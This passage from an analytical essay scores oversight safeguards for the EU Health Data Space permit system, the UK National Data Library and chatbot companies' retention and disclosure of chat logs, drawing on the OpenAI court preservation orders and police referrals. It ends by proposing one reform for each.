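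Suppose a company wants to train software to read mammograms. The company tells the access body which records it needs, who will see them and what it will do with them. The body has three months to decide, or six in complex cases. If it approves the request, it issues a permit, collects the records from the hospitals and puts them in a "secure processing environment", a closed computer system where named company employees can work on them. The records are anonymous unless the company shows that it needs more detail, in which case codes replace the patients' names.

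Access bodies may grant access only for the six purposes in Article 53. Three of them (public health, policymaking and official statistics) are reserved for public authorities and their contractors. A company would normally rely on scientific research, which includes "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms". The research has to aim at benefiting patients, health professionals or administrators, but almost any developer of medical software could make that case. This makes the scientific research purpose nearly as broad as "research and innovation".

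Article 54 sets firmer limits by banning particular uses. Nobody may use data obtained through a permit for advertising, for decisions about job offers, or to exclude people from insurance or change their premiums. A permit must also include a detailed description of its purpose, and a user who wants to use the data for something else must apply for an amendment.

The insurer in the hypothetical hospital scan pool would therefore get no permit to use the scans to price its policies. It might not need one, because it bought access by contract, and under Article 1(8) the Regulation "shall not affect access" that public or private bodies agree by contract. Article 1(7) also preserves national laws that give public authorities, or private bodies with a public task, their own access to health data. Article 1(9) excludes data processing by the police and prosecutors. A detective with a court order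 under national law might obtain records that a researcher could see only with a permit.

The Regulation fails on scope. Its defenders can say that it was meant to add a controlled route to health data, not to close the old ones. Canceling every existing research contract would have halted useful studies, and the General Data Protection Regulation still applies to those contracts. Legislators also stated the exceptions in the first article, whereas Australians learned of section 280 from phone companies. The Commission must evaluate the national access routes by March 2035.

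A trained model could also let insurers benefit from the data despite the ban on using it for insurance pricing. Under Article 73, users may download only non-personal data from the closed system, and the article doesn't mention models. Models sometimes memorize parts of their training data, so a strict access body might refuse to release a model that a lenient one would release. If the company then sold its mammogram model to an insurer, the insurer could adapt it and run it on its own customers' scans. It is unclear whether Article 54 would apply, because the insurer would be using a model rather than "electronic health data obtained via a data permit".

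### What the access bodies can see and stop

The safeguards on the permit route itself are strong. The access body controls the closed system, which must log who each user is and what they did. The body checks everything users want to download and can demand any information it needs to verify compliance. It must also arrange regular audits, including by outsiders.

If a user breaks the rules, Article 63 gives the body "the power to revoke the data permit" and to stop the processing. It can also bar the user from access for up to five years. The maximum fine for banned uses or trying to identify patients is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

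The Commission cannot add a purpose by itself. Article 97 lets it amend the Regulation only on technical subjects, such as the label that describes a dataset's quality. Changing the purposes or the bans requires an ordinary EU law. The Regulation gets a partial score on this test because an ordinary EU law was enough to undo the deletion order against Europol. The Commission must report by March 2033 on whether the purposes need updating.

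Access bodies can also widen a purpose without any amendment by interpreting it broadly. The European Patients' Forum's *European Health Data Space implementation* (2026) notes that the Regulation gives examples of "public interest" but no definition. The forum's German member group worries about Germany's access body, which admits applicants who can show a "scientific interest". Guidelines for access bodies are due by the end of 2026, but they are not legally binding, according to the industry association MedTech Europe (2026).

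The independence test is harder to score because the bodies don't all exist yet. Governments have until March 26, 2027, to name them, and Article 55 allows them to choose "internal services of public sector bodies", which could mean a unit inside a health ministry. Staff must act independently and avoid conflicts of interest, but the Regulation has no rule on who appoints the head of an access body or on what grounds a minister may remove them. The fees a body charges applicants can't exceed its costs, so it has little financial reason to approve a bad application, but a ministry that wants to attract drug companies might have other reasons to approve one.

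The Commission's 2022 proposal would have issued a permit automatically if an access body missed its deadline. The final text dropped that rule, which strengthened the bodies because an understaffed one can delay a use without approving it.

The speed of permits is still disputed. In June 2026 Commissioner Olivér Várhelyi held a meeting on putting the law into practice. The European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the European Health Data Space Regulation* (2026) announced that the Commission wanted the benefits "with minimal administrative burden" and would take input "particularly" from industry, although researchers and patient groups also attended. The patients' forum fears that shorter deadlines will leave too little time for ethical review. The Commission's concern is reasonable, since slow permits delay research that could help patients. But the forum's French member reports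 that independent evaluation in France already takes a reasonable time, so faster permits need not mean weaker review.

### What patients can do, and what nobody can test yet

Patients will have better information than people in any of the earlier cases. Access bodies must publish every permit and every refusal, with reasons, within 30 working days, and must list who has received which datasets and why. Patients can complain to the access body, claim compensation for damage and have a nonprofit group complain for them.

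Patients can also opt out without giving a reason, but this doesn't affect existing permits. A permit can last ten years, with one extension of up to ten more. If a body issues a permit in April 2029 and a patient opts out that May, the user may keep working with the patient's records until 2039, and perhaps until 2049. Governments may pass laws that let public health authorities use the records of people who have opted out.

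The tests of consequence and record have no results yet, because most of the rules on secondary use start on March 26, 2029. The rules for genetic data, clinical trials and several other categories start in 2031. Spain's portal already lists more than 330 datasets, according to datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open data site, but Spain's permit system also starts in 2029.

Much of the detail is also unfinished. The Commission published draft technical rules for the cross-border network only in September 2026, according to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian database of EU law. Its guidelines on enforcement are not due until March 2032, three years after the first permits. Each government decides whether access bodies may fine public authorities, so a ministry that misuses the data might lose its permit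 but pay no fine.

### The National Data Library as it stands

The British Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised a National Data Library that would support public services "whilst maintaining strong safeguards", as quoted in James O'Malley's *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced more than £100 million for the library in June 2025, and Global Government Forum's *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project* (2026) reported its launch a year later. In July 2026, the OECD's *UK National Data Library (NDL)* (2026) described it as a "central infrastructure" for managing and sharing public sector data.

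The existing library is more modest. In a written exchange in *Research* (Spencer and Peacock, 2026), the opposition MP Ben Spencer asked how many datasets the library had opened to accredited researchers and to commercial developers, and how long access took. The minister, Stephanie Peacock, replied in October that the library is a "transformation" of the government's open data portal. It lists more than 46,000 datasets, and its team has added over 80 pages that gather data on common topics. Most of the data needs no approval, so the minister gave no waiting times. For the few datasets that require a license, the library sends users to the publisher and does not track what happens next.

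The library's staff give a similar account. Lanman and Panayotova (2026) write in *The National Data Library* that the site links to data that public bodies publish "rather than holding it centrally". The staff have mainly worked on repairing the site so far, cutting the share of broken links from over 30% to about 7%.

The government's best defence is that a list of bus timetables and rainfall records doesn't need an oversight board, and that a permit system would only make the data harder to use. Mission creep isn't a danger for data that anyone may already use for any purpose, provided that the publishers removed personal details properly.

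But the government has also associated the library's name with projects that use data it could never publish. In January 2026 the UK government (2026) listed five pilots on linking data across public services, including one to target help with energy bills and another to reduce paperwork for people with long-term health conditions. The library's launch came with the Early Years Kickstarter. Durkee, Gaydhani and Richards (2026), in *Connecting data to enable modern digital government*, explain that this project is exploring how to connect the information that different services hold about children, so that children get help before they start school.

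A family might well welcome that. But the records would still be among the most sensitive a government has, and a council could later want to use the same links to investigate parents or check benefit claims. A website that lists open datasets provides none of the safeguards such data needs.

### What rests on statute and what on policy

The library seems to have no act of Parliament establishing it. Peacock's answer cites none, and ministers have funded the project, renamed the old portal and moved it between departments without passing a law to do so. The Government Digital Service's page *About the National Data Library* still places the site in DSIT, but by October the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport was answering for it. The promises made about the library therefore have very different foundations.

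| Promise | What it rests on | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The site links to published data and holds none centrally | Policy | The department |
| Outside experts scrutinize the plans | An advisory group's terms of reference | The department, which has ended the group |
| Users of some datasets follow license conditions | The publisher's license | The publisher |
| Projects handle personal data lawfully | Data protection law | Parliament |
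| Public bodies share records only for listed aims | The Digital Economy Act 2017, if a project relies on it | Ministers, with the approval of both houses |

The 2017 act is a general data-sharing law that could suit projects such as the one on energy bills. It lets listed public bodies share personal information to improve particular services and makes unauthorized disclosure of that information a crime. Ministers can add new aims for sharing by regulation, which is easier than passing an act but harder than editing a web page.

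The advisory group was the only overseer set up specifically for the library. DSIT created it in September 2025 and invited its members for 12 months. One of its two chairs was the official in charge of the library. DSIT's *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* lists "scrutiny" among the group's objectives but adds that it "does not hold decision-making authority". The group may have improved the library's design, but it had concluded by September 2026. The government was then just starting to explore connected records, and a standing overseer would have had more to do.

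In early 2025, DSIT paid the polling firm Ipsos to ask people about a hypothetical data library. DSIT's *Research into public attitudes towards government data sharing* reports that participants were broadly open to the idea once they understood it, and that they expected strict access controls, transparency about how the data was used and a say in the design. Apart from general data protection law, nothing yet obliges the government to provide these.

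### Chat logs as evidence

Chatbot companies keep conversations so that users can return to them, and to run the service and look for misuse. OpenAI's policy was to remove deleted and "temporary" ChatGPT conversations after 30 days unless it was legally obliged to keep them. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) notes in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that a similar limit applied to outputs that business customers received through OpenAI's programming interface.

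The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, alleging that its models can reproduce their articles word for word. OpenAI's chat logs could be used to check how often this happens, and in January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI stop deleting them. The court refused a blanket order but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymize the chats of users who wanted them deleted, according to Law360's *OpenAI*.

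The publishers tried again, arguing that users delete many chats. On May 13, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. Three days later, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Wang declined to reconsider.

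The order covered temporary chats and API responses, among other things, according to LexBlog's *Too Big to Preserve* (2025). OpenAI did not tell users until June 5, 23 days after the order, that it was keeping their deleted conversations for a lawsuit, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*.

Unlike the operators in most earlier cases, OpenAI wanted to delete the data, but an outsider forced the company to keep it. OpenAI's formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), called the order "sweeping, unprecedented" and a threat to the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. The company also had its own interest in objecting, since the missing logs might have helped its opponents. The privacy argument was still sound, but the district judge rejected the objection later in June. Wang also rejected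 a ChatGPT user's request to join the case to defend users' privacy.

The court had reasons for its order, since parties to an American lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, and a defendant who could delete it under its own policy would have an easy way to win. The order also kept the logs apart from OpenAI's other data. Still, the duty to preserve evidence is a general legal power, much like section 280 in Australia. It was not written with chatbots in mind, and it applies to any relevant data a company holds.

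OpenAI has agreed with certain businesses not to store their inputs or outputs, so it had nothing of theirs to preserve under the order. The order also did not affect OpenAI's product for large companies. Ordinary users had weaker protection, because they relied on OpenAI's promise to delete their data.

On October 9, 2025, Wang ended OpenAI's duty to keep new logs. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, along with data from accounts the publishers had flagged, according to *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (Willison, 2025). The logs thus changed from service data into evidence without any change to the product or the company's aims, and the saved logs remained evidence after the order ended.

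### Twenty million conversations

In November 2025 Wang ordered a larger disclosure, requiring OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The publishers had wanted 120 million, and OpenAI had suggested the smaller sample. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. It argued that 99.99% of them were irrelevant to the case, which would leave about 2,000 relevant ones. The district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

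The sample dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. Most of the people in it had presumably only left old chats in their accounts. Removing names and email addresses helps, but people tell chatbots about their illnesses, employers and marriages, and a few such details together can identify someone. The judges relied partly on rules that limit who on the publishers' side may see the logs. Those rules bind the lawyers and experts in this case but do not stop another litigant from requesting its own sample.

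Australia bars civil litigants from obtaining records held solely to comply with its data retention law. OpenAI's users had no comparable protection, and the company kept their deleted chats because of a civil lawsuit.

### When a company calls the police

Police can demand chats with a warrant, as they can email. Companies can also hand them over without being asked. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it uses software to flag conversations in which users seem to be planning to hurt others, and that a small team of employees reads them. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company "may refer" the case to the police. It said it was not referring self-harm cases at the time, out of respect for users' privacy.

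The word "may" leaves the decision with the company. No outsider checks whether a referral met the standard, and the person concerned might never learn why the police came. The company can also change the standard at any time. In February 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, it emerged that OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier and decided the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police. Canadian ministers demanded an explanation, and OpenAI said it would refer more such cases.

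It is hard to blame the company for that. If staff have read what looks like a murder plan, keeping silent can lead to deaths, and US law allows companies to disclose messages in such an emergency. But the pressure is only to report more, because a missed threat becomes a national scandal while a needless police visit to a novelist or a depressed teenager rarely reaches the news. A company that decides alone will probably refer more people over time, and it could start reporting drug or immigration offenses without asking anyone.

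An independent official couldn't approve every urgent referral beforehand, but could review them afterward. Companies could at least publish how many referrals they make and what the police did with them. Australian phone companies already report how often they volunteer records.

### Company money for public overseers

AI companies have also begun to help the public bodies that oversee governments' use of AI. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) announced $5 million in training, technical support and credits for these bodies over the next year. The company will also help them test tools for examining the records behind officials' AI-assisted decisions, including the system's inputs and outputs.

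Many overseers are short of staff and technical skill. Reviewers who read files one at a time cannot keep up with software that makes thousands of recommendations a day.

On independence, OpenAI says the participating institutions "will retain control of the evidence, outputs, and findings" and that its tools will work with other companies' models where feasible. If the contracts contain those terms, OpenAI could not suppress a report it disliked.

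An overseer that controls its own findings may still not be fully independent, even if everyone acts in good faith. OpenAI supplies AI for national security work, so an overseer might use OpenAI's tools to examine a decision that OpenAI's models influenced. A tool can miss the same errors as the system it examines, particularly if both rely on the same model. Credits also have to be spent on OpenAI's products, and an office that builds its procedures around those products may find it hard to switch when the credits run out.

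A common fund, like the pool that paid the auditors in the environmental trial, would deal with much of the problem. AI companies could pay into it, a legislature or audit office could manage it, and overseers could choose their own tools. Until such a fund exists, an overseer that accepts the credits should publish the terms and check some of its findings with another supplier's tool.

### The scores, and one change for each body

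All the European scores except the one for scope are for the permit route. The British scores cover the safeguards for the whole library, including the projects that link personal records, because most of the tests would be irrelevant to its open datasets alone.

| Test | European Health Data Space | UK National Data Library | Company chat logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | 0: contracts, national laws and police work are outside | 0: departments can connect records under general laws | 0: litigants and police can reach whatever the company keeps |
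| Change | 1: takes an ordinary EU law | 0: the department decides | 0: the company decides |
| Sight | 2: the access body runs the system and its logs | 0: advisers saw only plans, and nobody tracks license requests | 0: outsiders see what the company chooses or a court demands |
| Independence | 1: an access body may be part of a ministry | 0: the department picked its advisers and ended the group | 0: the reviewers are employees |
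| Stopping power | 2: can revoke a permit and halt the work | 0: the advisers had none | 1: a judge can refuse a litigant, but nobody can stop a referral |
| Consequence | ?: no fines before 2029 | ?: no known breach | 0: overriding the deletion promise cost nobody anything |
| Standing | 2: public permits, complaints and compensation | ?: depends on how the projects use records | 1: users found out late, and the court would not hear one who tried to join |
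| Record | ?: no decisions before 2029 | 0: the advisers could not refuse anything | 1: the refusal of January 2025 lasted under four months |

The most useful change to the European Health Data Space would be to amend Article 1(8) so that the bans in Article 54, the duty to publish and the power to stop a use also apply to access by contract. This would raise only the scope score, to 1, because national laws and the police would remain outside. But the safeguards that earned good scores for sight, stopping power and standing would then cover many uses that now escape them. Hospitals would object to the paperwork, though light registration for low-risk contracts might be enough.

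Parliament could pass a single clause barring anyone from linking personal records under the National Data Library's name without the consent of an independent body that publishes its decisions. If the act also protected the body's members from dismissal and gave them access to the projects' logs, it would improve the scores for scope, change, sight, independence, stopping power and standing. The government could leave the open datasets as they are. This would be easiest now, while the projects are small and no department depends on them.

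For chat logs, the missing safeguard is a law that makes a user's deletion request binding on the company and on civil litigants, and gives the user a right to sue. Such a law would improve the scores for scope, change, consequence and standing, although police with a warrant could still get undeleted chats. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has asked for a broader "AI privilege" like the one that protects conversations with a lawyer. That would benefit users, but it could also hide evidence of what a company's models do.

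A rule limited to deleted chats would hide less. The publishers won 20 million conversations from before the preservation order, so they did not need the deleted chats to get a large sample. The publishers could reply that people who use a chatbot to get around a paywall are more likely to delete the evidence, and a court might then need a way to measure how many do. OpenAI could measure this by searching each chat for copied articles just before deleting it and keeping only the totals.
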